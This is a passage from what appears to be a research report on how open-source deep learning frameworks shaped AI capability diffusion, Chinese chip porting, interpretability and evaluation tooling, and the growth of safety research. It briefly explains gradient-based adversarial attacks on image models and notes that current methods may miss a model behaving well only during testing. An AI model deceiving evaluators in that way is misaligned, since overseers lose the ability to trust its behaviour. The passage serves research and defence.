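| Measure | United States | China | Companies, all countries |
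|---|---|---|---|
| AI papers in computer science, 2024 | 7.3% | 17.8% | 11.5% |
| 100 most-cited AI papers, 2024 | 46 | 41 | 6 |
| GitHub AI projects with at least ten stars, 2025 | 31.7% | 11.0% | not reported |
| Notable AI models, 2025 (95 in total) | 50 | 30 | 87 |

The shares of papers look low because the database listed no country for 39 per cent of papers in 2024. China produced about 29 per cent of the papers with a known country, and the United States about 12 per cent. Europe produced 11.1 per cent of all papers, including those with no country listed, and India 7.6 per cent.

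GitHub projects are the clearest sign of diffusion. The American share of projects with at least ten stars was nearly 80 per cent in 2011 and has fallen steadily since, while Europe's has reached 24 per cent and India's 5 per cent. China's measured share is 11 per cent, but its true share is probably higher because many Chinese programmers use domestic sites such as Gitee. American projects have received about 43 per cent of all stars, well above their share of projects, so attention is less evenly spread than activity.

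The 95 notable models are closer to the frontier, though some were chosen for their citations or historical importance. South Korea, the next country after China, produced only five, while OpenAI, Google and Alibaba released 42. Europe has a quarter of the GitHub projects but produced two of the notable models. One would expect this gap if free software spread the ability to build AI systems much further than the ability to build the best ones.

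Companies produced 19 of the 100 most-cited papers in 2022 and 6 in 2024, while their share of notable models rose. Since they still build nearly all the notable models, they are probably publishing less of their best work. Conference papers, which Ahmed and Wahed used for the years up to 2019, have therefore become a worse guide to who leads.

### Chinese companies and American frameworks

China gained from the frameworks early. *China's reliance on US-origin platforms for deep learning raises questions*, a South China Morning Post article by Hu and Soo, describes a Shanghai start-up that used TensorFlow and PyTorch to build software for finding abnormalities in X-rays. According to the article, nearly all small and medium-sized Chinese AI companies relied on US frameworks because writing their own would have taken too much time, money and talent. Some people in the industry feared losing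 access and wanted a popular Chinese alternative.

The search company Baidu published a deep learning framework, PaddlePaddle, in 2016. China Daily reported that it had 4.06 million developers and that the market research firm IDC ranked it first among deep learning platforms in China in December 2021, ahead of TensorFlow and PyTorch. Huawei, which makes phones, network equipment and AI chips, followed with MindSpore in 2020. The state also took an interest. The *White Paper on AI Framework Development* (2022) from CAICT, a think tank under China's industry ministry, stressed the importance of frameworks and covered both PaddlePaddle and MindSpore at length.

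Estimates of MindSpore's popularity differ. Chen's *The rise of China's AI framework* puts its share of the Chinese market at nearly 30 per cent in 2024. *China's Drive Toward Self-Reliance in Artificial Intelligence* (Chang, Arcesati and Hmaidi, 2025) reports that a search of Gitee, where Huawei develops MindSpore, returned 684 results for it, compared with more than 10,000 each for TensorFlow and PyTorch. The two figures may measure different things, since a large company can adopt a framework without publishing any code. The Gitee search is a better guide to what independent developers choose, and it suggests that most still prefer the American tools. Huawei seems to recognise this preference, since it joined the PyTorch Foundation as a premier member in 2023 and writes extensions that let PyTorch and TensorFlow run on its Ascend chips.

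The leading Chinese models also depend on this software, at least when people run them. *On the Limitations of Non-GPU AI Accelerators for Large-Model Inference* (Yu, 2026) reports running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips with vLLM, a PyTorch Foundation project, and a Huawei adapter for PyTorch. Training software is harder to identify because published weights don't reveal it, and Stanford HAI found that 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came without their training code. Even Huawei may train with PyTorch. *Pangu Ultra*, a 2025 paper on a large model that Huawei trained on its own chips, cites Ascend's PyTorch documentation and Megatron-LM, NVIDIA's PyTorch-based training library, though a citation doesn't prove that the team used the software.

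By March 2025, five of the top 20 models on Chatbot Arena were Chinese, including DeepSeek-R1 in sixth place. The site ranks chatbots by having volunteers compare them without knowing their names. Over a decade, it is hard to separate the spread of existing capabilities from advances at the frontier, because the open-source frameworks that first helped Chinese companies copy known systems also helped train the engineers who later competed with the leaders.

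### Why code fails or slows down on other chips

A PyTorch program can run on any chip that has a kernel for each operation in the program. A kernel is a small routine written for one kind of chip. On NVIDIA's chips, the kernels use CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. On Ascend chips, the adapter matches each PyTorch operation to a kernel in CANN, Huawei's equivalent of CUDA. The program stops if a kernel is missing and runs slowly if a kernel is poorly tuned. If a kernel handles fewer number formats than its CUDA counterpart, the program may stop or give less precise results.

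Mince and colleagues found all of these problems when they moved individual functions between NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. In those tests, 44 per cent of PyTorch functions failed at least partly on TPUs. Missing kernels were the most common cause of failure in all three frameworks. Number formats caused more than 30 per cent of PyTorch's failures. For example, a TPU could label a number as double precision but store it in single precision.

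Some functions slowed down far more than others. PyTorch's function for ranking the items in a list took 0.16 milliseconds on the GPU and 948 on the TPU, about 6,000 times as long, whereas a standard image-processing layer took only 1.5 times as long. With PyTorch, the TPU also sat idle while data arrived. TensorFlow partly avoided this by preparing the next data during the calculation. But 92 per cent of the functions in Google's own JAX ran faster on the TPU. Moving to a more powerful GPU barely changed the failure rates, so the software caused most of the failures.

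The evidence on Chinese chips, which Mince and colleagues didn't test, comes from individual projects. Yu needed twelve changes to the source code of Huawei's version of vLLM to run two large models on 16 Ascend chips. One fault merged separate streams of data as they passed from one group of chips to the next, which corrupted the output without any error message. Yu also had to switch off features that would have made the models faster, and the chips sometimes crashed under heavy load. Both models eventually worked, and one matched or exceeded its reference scores on two image question-answering tests.

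Smaller jobs can be much easier. *Your Models Have Thought Enough*, a 2025 paper on shortening models' reasoning, describes training a Huawei model with seven billion weights on eight Ascend chips. To adapt, the team mainly turned off PyTorch's compiler, which the chips didn't support, and adjusted a few settings and the model's interface. Yu's models were far larger, at 300 and 540 gigabytes, and used newer designs that Huawei's software barely supported.

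Developers can avoid some of the trouble by using the chip maker's own framework. *AcOrch* (2026) cites tests in which Ascend chips performed better with MindSpore than with PyTorch, much as TPUs work best with JAX. *MindVL* (2025) argues that Ascend needs a dedicated training framework because simply adapting CUDA-based frameworks is costly and reduces performance. But a team that switches to MindSpore gives up most of the code and help that PyTorch users share.

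### What this means for export controls

The United States and its allies restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China. Chang and colleagues point out that these countries can't restrict frameworks in the same way, because the code is already public under permissive licences. The controls can therefore limit Chinese companies' computing power, but not their access to the basic tools of deep learning.

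Software still makes the controls on chips more effective. A company that loses access to NVIDIA's chips also loses years of work on CUDA kernels. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910B is about as fast as NVIDIA's A100, but Chang and colleagues report frequent crashes and say that a model written for one Ascend chip may need significant changes for the next. DeepSeek reportedly considered the newer 910C inadequate for training. In 2024, Huawei sold about 200,000 AI chips, while NVIDIA sold more than a million of one chip, the H20, in China alone.

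Open frameworks also help Huawei work around this problem. Because PyTorch's code is available, Huawei can write one adapter and offer its Ascend chips to everyone who already uses PyTorch. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) presents this as a way to lower the barrier to adopting Ascend. Developers can also share each fix, so the software penalty for any given model should shrink over time, although software fixes do not relieve a shortage of chips.

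New model designs need new software support, and Yu's worst problems were in the newest parts of DeepSeek's model, where Huawei's support was least mature. Chip controls should therefore slow Chinese work at the frontier more than the use of established methods, which need fewer chips and have better-tested kernels. The controls can also slow safety work. One of Yu's two projects, which used DeepSeek's model to score how safely twenty other language models answered tens of thousands of questions, ran into the same crashes.

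## What did interpretability and other safety work gain from the same tools?

Interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside trained networks, probably gained more from open frameworks than anyone else in safety research, because explaining a network takes much the same software as training one. People who test models from the outside gained less. The frameworks could not give either group access to the strongest models.

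### One backward pass, two uses

In the earlier one-weight example, the backward pass gave a derivative of 6 with respect to the weight and 4 with respect to the input. A training program uses the 6 to correct the weight, while a researcher trying to explain the model keeps the weight fixed and uses the 4, which measures how sensitive the loss is to the input. Raising the input x from 3 to 3.1 should add about 0.4 to the loss, which actually rises from 1 to 1.44.

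*Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) used a network that gave each photograph a score for each of 1,000 classes of object. The researchers computed the derivative of one class's score with respect to every pixel, kept the largest absolute value among the pixel's colours, and displayed the results as an image called a saliency map. The brightest pixels are those where a small change would alter the score most, and they often coincide with the object. The team used these maps to locate objects in a 2013 competition and failed on 46.4 per cent of the images. The winner failed on 29.9 per cent, but had trained its system on images with the objects' positions marked, which saliency maps do not need.

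The same derivatives can also produce a new image. For feature visualisation, a researcher starts with a blank image I and repeatedly adjusts its pixels to increase

S(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S is the score for a class and ‖I‖² is the sum of the squared pixel values. The penalty, whose strength is λ, stops the pixels from growing without limit. Take an image with only two pixels, p and q, and a score of 3p − q. The saliency map is 3 for p and 1 for q, so p matters three times as much. With λ at 0.5, the adjustments stop at p = 3 and q = −1, an image that is bright in one pixel and dark in the other. That is the pattern the score responds to.

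Researchers can do the same for a single neuron inside the network. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out the algorithms a network has learned. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces its modern form partly to feature visualisations that Chris Olah and colleagues began publishing in 2017.

Neither technique required TensorFlow or PyTorch, because any program that trains a network by backpropagation already does most of the necessary calculation. Simonyan and colleagues used cuda-convnet, the toolbox behind the 2012 ImageNet winner. The general frameworks made it possible to study a wider range of networks with the same code. Matthew Zeiler and Rob Fergus had earlier built a special network to trace activity back towards the image. Simonyan and colleagues showed that its results were nearly the same as ordinary derivatives, which a framework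 can compute for any layer of almost any model.

Derivatives describe small changes, so they can mislead. Suppose a score equals x until x reaches 1 and then stays at 1. At x = 3 the derivative is zero, so a saliency map would show x as irrelevant, although removing it would cut the score from 1 to 0. Integrated gradients averages the derivative over the whole path from 0 to 3, which gives 1/3, and multiplies it by the distance, 3, to get the correct answer of 1. *Captum* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues, 2020) presented a free PyTorch library from Facebook that contains many methods of this family, others that alter the input and compare the outputs, and measures for judging the explanations. Researchers can therefore try several methods on one model without programming each from a paper.

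### Reading and changing values inside a running network

Researchers also make large changes to a network's intermediate values, or activations, and observe how the output changes. PyTorch suits this because a model consists of modules, such as layers, that run one after another as ordinary code. A researcher can attach a function, known as a hook, to a module without changing the model's own code. PyTorch calls the hook with the module's activations each time the module runs. The hook can save them or return different values, which PyTorch then passes to the rest of the network.

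*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model with eight billion weights. The researchers gave the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in one layer to a high value. This reversed the meaning of its answer, so that it could produce "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention took six lines of code with PyTorch hooks and three with NNsight, the researchers' free extension of PyTorch.

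NNsight records an experiment as a graph, using a definition adapted from Theano's, and runs the graph only when it is complete. Many researchers had been glad to leave this older approach behind, but the delay is useful here because the software can send the finished graph to another computer that already has the model in memory.

### Activation patching by hand

Activation patching shows which parts of a network cause a difference between two outputs. The researcher runs the network on one input, saves its activations, and copies some of them into a run on another input.

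Suppose a network has two activations, a and b, and its output is 2a + b. A first input gives a = 3 and b = 1, so the output is 7. A second input gives a = 1 and b = 0, so the output is 2. Copying a from the first run into the second gives 2 × 3 + 0 = 6. The share of the difference that this recovers is

(6 − 2) ÷ (7 − 2) = 80%

Copying b instead gives 2 × 1 + 1 = 3, which recovers 20 per cent. The activation a therefore accounts for most of the difference between these two inputs.

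When researchers patch activations in a language model, their choice of prompts determines what they can learn. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". If copying one layer's activations from the Louvre run into the Colosseum run moves the answer from Rome towards Paris, that layer carries information about the landmark. Replacing the Louvre prompt with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum would instead help researchers find where the model represents which language the text is in. The method can't detect anything that both prompts share, such as being a statement about a place.

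The direction of copying matters too. The top row of the table repeats the example above. In the other rows, a and b are both 1 in the first run and both 0 in the second.

| Output | Copy a from the first run into the second | Copy a from the second run into the first |
|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | recovers 80% | removes 80% |
| 1 only if a and b are both 1 | recovers 0% | removes 100% |
| 1 if either a or b is 1 | recovers 100% | removes 0% |

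Software that makes these experiments easy to run also makes it easier to draw the wrong conclusions from them. For example, someone who copied in only one direction could conclude that *a* does nothing in one of the lower rows. Real models contain this kind of redundancy. Researchers have disabled an attention head, a component that moves information between words, and found that another head took over its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, so the disabled head looked less than a third as important as it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, a 2023 study of models with up to six billion weights, found that the choice of metric and method could also change how results were interpreted.

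The saving in effort is still large. In tests by Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, patching a batch of 32 sentences in Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second on a powerful machine. At that speed, one could test all 32 layers at ten word positions in under two minutes. Bigger searches can use a shortcut called attribution patching, which also relies on automatic differentiation. It estimates the effect of each patch by multiplying the change in the activation by the derivative of the output with respect to that activation. In the example, a changes by 2 and the output's derivative with respect to a is 2, so the estimate is 4, which matches the output's rise from 2 to 6. A single backward pass gives estimates for every activation, though in a real network they are only approximate.

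### From Lucid to circuit tracing

Google researchers built Lucid, an early library for feature visualisation, on TensorFlow. As interpretability researchers moved to PyTorch, they needed a new version, and *TorchEsegeta* (2021) describes one called Lucent. TorchEsegeta combines Lucent, Captum and several other libraries, and extends their methods to models that divide an image into regions. Its developers could start from working code for each method, an advantage that capability researchers also get from sharing a framework.

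Researchers studying language models needed different tools. Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after leaving Anthropic's interpretability team and becoming, in Nanda's words, "extremely frustrated by the state of open source tooling". There was excellent free software for using and training models, but little for examining their internals. TransformerLens gives the parts of different models consistent names, saves any activation on request and lets the user edit it. Its documentation lists eight research projects from its early years, including one in which Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small network that had learned modular arithmetic, but the list is clearly incomplete. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models count characters, used the library on twelve versions of the open-weight models Qwen, Gemma and Llama.

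Developers had to adapt early versions of TransformerLens by hand to each model design, and Dumas (2025) notes that the converted models did not match the originals exactly. NNsight runs the original code, but the same parts have different names in different models. Dumas's library, *nnterp*, adds common names to NNsight so that the same experiment can run on more than 50 models. Version 3 of TransformerLens now keeps the original weights by default and supports more than 9,000 models.

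Other tools train extra networks to make activations readable. Many neurons seemed to respond to several unrelated things, so researchers began to use sparse autoencoders, which are trained to reproduce a layer's activations accurately by combining as few "features" as possible from a large set. Researchers train these autoencoders like other neural networks, so they benefit from everything that makes PyTorch good for training. Barez and colleagues report that by mid-2024 the method worked on models with billions of weights, but that some features never activate, some are duplicates, and some change when training starts again from different random numbers.

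SAELens, the free library that now houses autoencoder functions formerly in TransformerLens, helps measure such faults. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) describes a benchmark in SAELens with about 16,000 artificial features. Because the developers created the features, they know the right answer and can check how much of it an autoencoder finds. Nobody knows the right answer for a real language model, so a plausible label for a feature is hard to verify. The developers have used the benchmark to compare five autoencoder designs.

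Circuit tracing estimates how features influence each other as a model produces an answer. *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (Anthropic, 2025) announced a free library for this, written by two participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme. The library produces attribution graphs, which are diagrams that partly reveal the steps behind one output. Users can view them on Neuronpedia, a public site for interpretability data.

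*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) shows how to test such a diagram. Asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model answers Austin, apparently by going from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to its capital. When the user suppresses the features for "capital", the answer becomes Texas. Suppressing "Texas" produces Albany, the capital of New York, and adding a California feature produces Sacramento. Lin regards the two suppressions as strong evidence for the proposed steps, though not proof.

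The release soon led to further work. By August 2025, researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, the interpretability company Goodfire and two non-profit groups had published a joint report on circuit tracing. Four teams together built and compared eleven designs for transcoders, networks that imitate a layer's calculation with readable features. In 2026 the research group OpenMOSS extended the diagrams to attention heads, which Anthropic's method had left unexplained, and the library added support for transcoders that Meta researchers had trained.

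This is good evidence that free tools led to more interpretability research, but weaker evidence that they made AI safer. Barez and colleagues write that it is unclear whether current methods can catch the failures that matter most, such as a model that behaves well only during testing. Companies can also use what interpretability researchers learn to improve their models.

### Testing robustness and dangerous abilities

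The input derivative that explains a model can also be used to attack it. In the one-weight example, the derivative of 4 meant that an attacker could raise the loss by raising x. A photograph gives the attacker many more inputs to change. Suppose it has 100,000 pixel values, each with a derivative of magnitude 0.01. Changing every value by 0.001 in the direction that raises the loss would increase it by about 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 1, though a person would see no difference in the photograph.

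CleverHans and Foolbox, two free libraries that work with the main frameworks, include ready-made attacks of this kind, so researchers can test a new defence against the same attacks as everyone else. Each step of adversarial training, a common defence, uses the input derivative to create an example the model handles badly and the weight derivative to train the model to handle it better. Robustness research therefore gained from frameworks as directly as interpretability did, though under Silva's narrow definition, such work on ordinary models doesn't count as safety research.

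Most tests of language models examine only their outputs. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) released Inspect, its toolkit for such tests, as open source in May 2024. Inspect gives a model a task with one or more steps, scores the result and keeps a detailed log, so other teams can repeat the test and compare models. More than 240 people have contributed to it.

A companion collection supplies the tests, which cover hacking skills, scientific knowledge and whether a model's safeguards hold up against harmful requests, among other things. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, report that it had over 70 tests after eight months. By 2026 it had more than 200. Volunteers wrote many of them in five-week programmes, in which a project manager supervised five to ten engineers. The volunteers checked whether their versions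 came within 5 per cent of published results. Often they didn't, because the original researchers had not published the exact settings of the model, an omission that came to light when others tried to repeat the tests in public.

Apollo Research, an independent safety organisation, dropped its own testing framework after trying Inspect for three months, saying that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves". METR, another independent evaluator, built its testing platform on Inspect and calls it "absolutely central". AISI published both statements to promote its work, so they are a favourable selection, but Apollo's decision to give up its own software is stronger evidence than praise alone.

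Inspect depends much less on PyTorch than TransformerLens does. It usually sends text to a company's model over the internet and processes the reply, and it needs a deep learning framework only when the tester runs an open-weight model. AISI could still have written something very similar if Google and Facebook had never released their frameworks. Inspect's success is therefore evidence that open safety tools are useful, but only weak evidence that open frameworks help safety work.

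### What free software cannot supply

Hooks are useful only to researchers who have a model to attach them to. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that some interpretability and alignment research needs the weights themselves, which companies' online services do not provide. Outsiders who have the weights but not the training data and code can study the finished model but cannot fully reproduce its training.

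Computing power is the next constraint, although it has little effect on small studies. A model with nine billion weights takes up about 18 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. All the experiments in the character-counting study ran on a machine with a single 48-gigabyte GPU. Good tools sharply cut the total cost of a project like that, as they do for the standard project in the earlier cost example. A model with 530 billion weights needs about a terabyte, or at least fourteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each, and the researcher must adapt the experiment to code that splits the model among them.

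Researchers have responded by studying small models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that scored below 40 per cent on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25 per cent. Better open-weight models were available for part of that time, so the team suspects that engineering and hardware constraints held researchers back. The survey dates from 2024, and researchers now use better models, though still small ones. Anthropic demonstrated its circuit-tracing library on models with one and two billion weights, and the 2026 extension to attention heads uses one with 1.7 billion. It is still unclear whether findings from such models apply to the strongest ones.

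The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a publicly funded service from Northeastern University, lets researchers study large open-weight models without hosting them on their own hardware. It keeps the models loaded on shared GPUs and runs experiments that researchers send through NNsight. In its developers' tests, using the service was faster than loading the model on one's own machine for models with three billion weights or more. NDIF lists 32 papers that used it. The software is free worldwide, but according to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the government-funded computing is available only to researchers with an American affiliation or collaborator.

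These tools don't give outside researchers access to the leading closed models. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), outside access to the internals of frontier systems is "currently highly limited", and even the ability to send prompts often depends on the developer's goodwill. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside evaluators typically get too little access, information and time, so they may miss a dangerous ability. The European Union's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but doesn't specify what counts as appropriate.

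Outsiders also lack records of how people use these systems. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) note in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* that only the companies can see user conversations and reports of safety incidents. PyTorch can help a university study why a model gives harmful advice, but not how often the public receives it.

### Did outsiders depend on free tools more?

Outside researchers probably depended on free safety tools more than well-funded laboratories did, though no known study has measured the difference. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which built its own equivalent of TransformerLens before that library existed. *Garcon* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this tool, which let researchers read and change activations in models too large for one computer. It took only about 1,000 lines of code, but it relied heavily on software that Anthropic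 already had for running large models. The company soon used Garcon for essentially all its interpretability work.

Nanda used Garcon at Anthropic, then found the same kind of research much harder outside without it. Because the researcher and skills were the same, the complaint about open tools is unusually informative, though it is still one person's experience and Nanda had a library to recommend. Outsiders did eventually benefit from Garcon, because its published description inspired the main features of TransformerLens.

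The difference is smaller for the underlying frameworks. Elhage and colleagues mention that researchers working on small models commonly used PyTorch hooks, and Garcon's way of replacing a value is modeled on how those hooks do it. Rich laboratories could have managed without free frameworks, but they used them too, so their safety teams also benefited.

Newcomers to safety research had the fewest alternatives to free tools. ARENA, a free course, teaches interpretability through exercises in TransformerLens. One of its students, Zach Goldfine, built a tool for repeating published interpretability experiments that can run on a laptop. Goldfine used it for a draft replication, on six open-weight models, of an Anthropic study of emotion concepts. Lin and colleagues also describe Michael Kenney, a physical scientist who applied a method from systems biology to attribution graphs. It is hard to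 see how either project could have happened without free tools, but two examples can't show how many people entered safety research because of them.

Researchers outside AI companies produce a substantial part of safety research. Strauss and colleagues counted 795 papers on safety and reliability from six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025, and 383 from five leading AI companies. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received more citations for this work than any of the universities did. The study covered only well-known universities and did not record which software the researchers used. Its counts show how much research could have been affected if outside researchers had lost their tools, but they can't be used to estimate how much would have been lost.

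The history of TransformerLens could be used to test whether researchers outside large laboratories depended on the library more than those inside. Its developers originally added model designs one at a time, so one could count each group's interpretability papers on each design before and after the library supported it. If outsiders depended on the library more, their papers should increase more. Popular models probably got support early, and interest in them was rising anyway, but comparing the two groups would remove some of that bias.

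Researchers may already be depending less on ready-made tools. Lin and colleagues say that building an interpretability tool with the help of a leading AI model is often a matter of "a few dollars and a well-crafted prompt". Outsiders can increasingly have AI write the tools they lack, but they cannot get a closed model's weights this way, so open weights are likely to matter more to them than any single library.

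## Has safety research grown faster than the rest of the field?

In percentage terms, safety research has grown much faster than the rest of AI research, but the rest has added far more papers. Most of the growth in safety research came after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, seven years after TensorFlow appeared. Open frameworks therefore can't have triggered that growth, though they may have contributed to its size.

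### Safety papers at three leading conferences

The most detailed yearly figures come from a 2026 classification of all 55,794 main-conference papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. A language model sorted the papers by title and abstract into four classes: safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, and general capabilities. The safety class is narrow and covers work on frontier systems and misalignment.

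| Year | Accepted papers | Safety papers | All other papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2,701 | 9 | 2,692 | 0.3% |
| 2020 | 3,669 | 26 | 3,643 | 0.7% |
| 2021 | 4,674 | 31 | 4,643 | 0.7% |
| 2022 | 4,998 | 48 | 4,950 | 1.0% |
| 2023 | 6,619 | 101 | 6,518 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 8,905 | 370 | 8,535 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 12,249 | 744 | 11,505 | 6.1% |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 11,979 | 999 | 10,980 | 8.3% |

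From 2019 to 2026, the yearly number of safety papers grew 111-fold, while the number of other papers grew about 4-fold. Safety's share of all papers rose 25-fold. But yearly output rose by 990 papers in safety and by 8,288 in the rest of the field, so the gap between them widened from 2,683 papers a year to 9,981. The gap would start to shrink only if safety made up more than half of the additional papers, and since 2019 it has made up about 11 per cent of them.

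The 111-fold figure depends heavily on its small starting count of nine papers in 2019. If the model had missed another nine safety papers that year, the actual growth would be 56-fold. A later starting point is more reliable. Between 2022 and 2025, the number of safety papers still grew much faster than the number of other papers, about 15-fold compared with 2.3-fold.

"All other papers" is only a rough stand-in for capability research, because it includes work on ethics and reliability. About a fifth of the safety class, 457 papers, is on alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and human preferences, and which companies also use to make their products more useful. Without these papers, safety's share over the whole period would fall from 4.2 to 3.4 per cent. The model's classifications also depend on how researchers described their own work, so if safety became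 a more attractive label after 2023, some of the growth is a change of wording.

Counts of conference papers leave out workshop papers, blog posts and most preprints, where much safety research appears. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a history of the field built from public records, counts arXiv preprints containing any of a set of safety phrases. These rose 11-fold, from 351 in 2021 to 3,813 in 2025, while safety papers at the three conferences rose 24-fold. Keyword counts are noisy, but the difference suggests that the conference figures somewhat exaggerate the field's growth, because safety researchers have also been shifting their work from other venues to the leading conferences.

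### Why other counts range from 2 to 12 per cent

Silva's count of papers at ten conferences gives a very similar result. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020 (0.5 per cent of the total) to 1,282 in 2025 (6.4 per cent), a 38-fold increase, compared with 2.7-fold for all other papers. The two projects are not fully independent, which weakens their agreement as evidence. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS supply 59 per cent of Silva's papers, and both projects used nearly the same four classes and relied on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

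Silva did more to check the results, however. A model from a different family agreed on 98 per cent of the first decisions about whether to keep a paper as a candidate for safety or ethics. A second stage cut the 3,172 safety candidates to 2,182 by removing papers in which safety was only a side issue. The two models agreed on 85 per cent of these decisions, which is only moderately good because most candidates passed, so some agreement was likely by chance. But the share of safety papers rose in the same way before and after the second stage, so the growth doesn't depend on how strict the test was.

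The answer depends largely on how safety research is defined. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) included robustness, uncertainty and all work on explaining models. Silva matched 1,882 of the papers classified as safety in that study, and the first stage of Silva's method classified only 27 per cent of them as safety, 31 per cent as reliability and 32 per cent as general machine learning.

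Under a broad definition, safety research has grown only a little faster than the rest of the field. A keyword search in *Brainrot* found about 600 safety papers at leading machine learning and language conferences in 2022, or 9 per cent of the total, and over 2,000 in 2025, or 12 per cent. That share rose by a third, while the share under a narrow definition at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS rose sixfold over the same years. The broad definition includes robustness and bias, which were already large subjects in 2022 and so had less room to grow quickly.

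The broad count of safety papers also grew more slowly than the literature on generative AI, the systems that most safety researchers now study. *Brainrot* counts about 900 papers on generative AI in 2022 and 9,000 in 2025, a tenfold increase, while the broad safety count grew about threefold. There were two safety papers for every three on generative AI in 2022 and about two for every nine in 2025. The categories overlap, so these ratios are rough, but the difference in growth is large.

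The lowest share comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that researchers published about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, around 2 per cent of all AI research. This is surprising because ETO's definition of safety is one of the broadest. The definition, given in *How we define AI safety*, covers any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job in real conditions with few harmful side effects, including work on robustness, bias, explanation and testing.

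| Count | What it covers | Definition of safety | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 classification | ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS | narrow | 1.0% in 2022, 6.1% in 2025 |
| Silva | ten conferences | narrow | 0.5% in 2020, 6.4% in 2025 |
| *Brainrot* | machine learning and language conferences | broad | 9% in 2022, 12% in 2025 |
| ETO | English-language AI articles of all kinds | broad | about 2% for 2018–2023 |

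The share of safety research in ETO's data is low because ETO counts a far larger literature. Leading conferences mostly publish new methods, while ETO also includes articles that apply AI to other subjects. About a tenth of English-language AI articles are on medical uses, according to *ETO's Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*. Hospital teams that train networks to read X-rays, for example, add to the total but rarely write about the networks' safety.

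An earlier edition, *ETO's The state of global AI safety research*, also gave 2 per cent, for 2017 to 2022. Both figures are six-year averages rounded to a whole number, so they are consistent with a rise from about 1 to 3 per cent within the period. The share probably did rise, because the yearly number of safety articles grew by 312 per cent between 2018 and 2023, while AI research as a whole grew much more slowly in the two largest producing countries.

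### Growth in the United States and China

ETO's later figures can be used to compare safety research with all AI research in each country. The safety counts come from *ETO's AI safety* page, and the totals come from its page on AI as a whole.

| Country, 2019–2024 | All AI articles | Growth | Safety articles | Growth | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 261,681 | 35% | 11,829 | 66% | 4.5% |
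| China | 459,932 | 119% | 6,772 | 365% | 1.5% |

Safety research grew faster than AI research as a whole in both China and the United States. Its share of yearly articles roughly doubled in China and rose by about a quarter in the United States, where it was already higher. India's safety output grew almost 16-fold. Safety research is spreading to new places, much as deep learning did, and free software probably makes this easier. But the leading work is still concentrated. American researchers contributed to 44 per cent of the most-cited safety articles from 2018 to 2023 and Chinese researchers to 18 per cent, and ETO lists Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the largest producers. The figures leave out articles published only in Chinese, so they may understate China's contribution.

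### Deep learning's effect against interpretability's

None of these counts separates causes. Ochiai and Matsuo tried to do so, and one of their results seems to favour capabilities. They made similar kinds of estimates for deep learning and interpretability in the same six AI fields. The average effect was 16.35 per cent for deep learning and 5.26 per cent for interpretability, a ratio of 3.1.

| Field | Deep learning | Interpretability | Ratio |
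|---|---|---|---|
| Classical AI | 5.05% | 1.54% | 3.3 |
| Computer vision | 42.15% | 17.44% | 2.4 |
| Data mining | 3.84% | 1.91% | 2.0 |
| Machine learning | 5.76% | 1.46% | 3.9 |
| Language processing | 35.31% | 4.09% | 8.6 |
| Speech recognition | 6.02% | 5.14% | 1.2 |

This is weak evidence about frameworks because the study compares the growth of research topics regardless of its cause. Many interpretability papers are also about neural networks, so the two topics overlap.

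Ochiai and Matsuo also used different periods for the two fields, comparing 2007–2011 with 2013–2017 for deep learning and 2010–2015 with 2016–2020 for interpretability. They split the interpretability periods at 2016 because LIME, a popular method for explaining individual predictions, appeared that year. The earlier interpretability period therefore includes the first years of the deep learning boom, and the later one ends before most of the recent growth in safety research.

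The deep learning estimates fail the parallel-trends test in five of the six fields, and they may not be in the same units as the interpretability estimates. The deep learning figures match the study's earlier estimates of relative change in the number of papers, but according to the text, the interpretability figures come from a formula for absolute change. If so, dividing one by the other has no clear meaning.

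The ratio would be hard to use even without these problems. It ranges from 1.2 in speech recognition to 8.6 in language processing, and the average gives each field equal weight regardless of size.

### Seven years after TensorFlow

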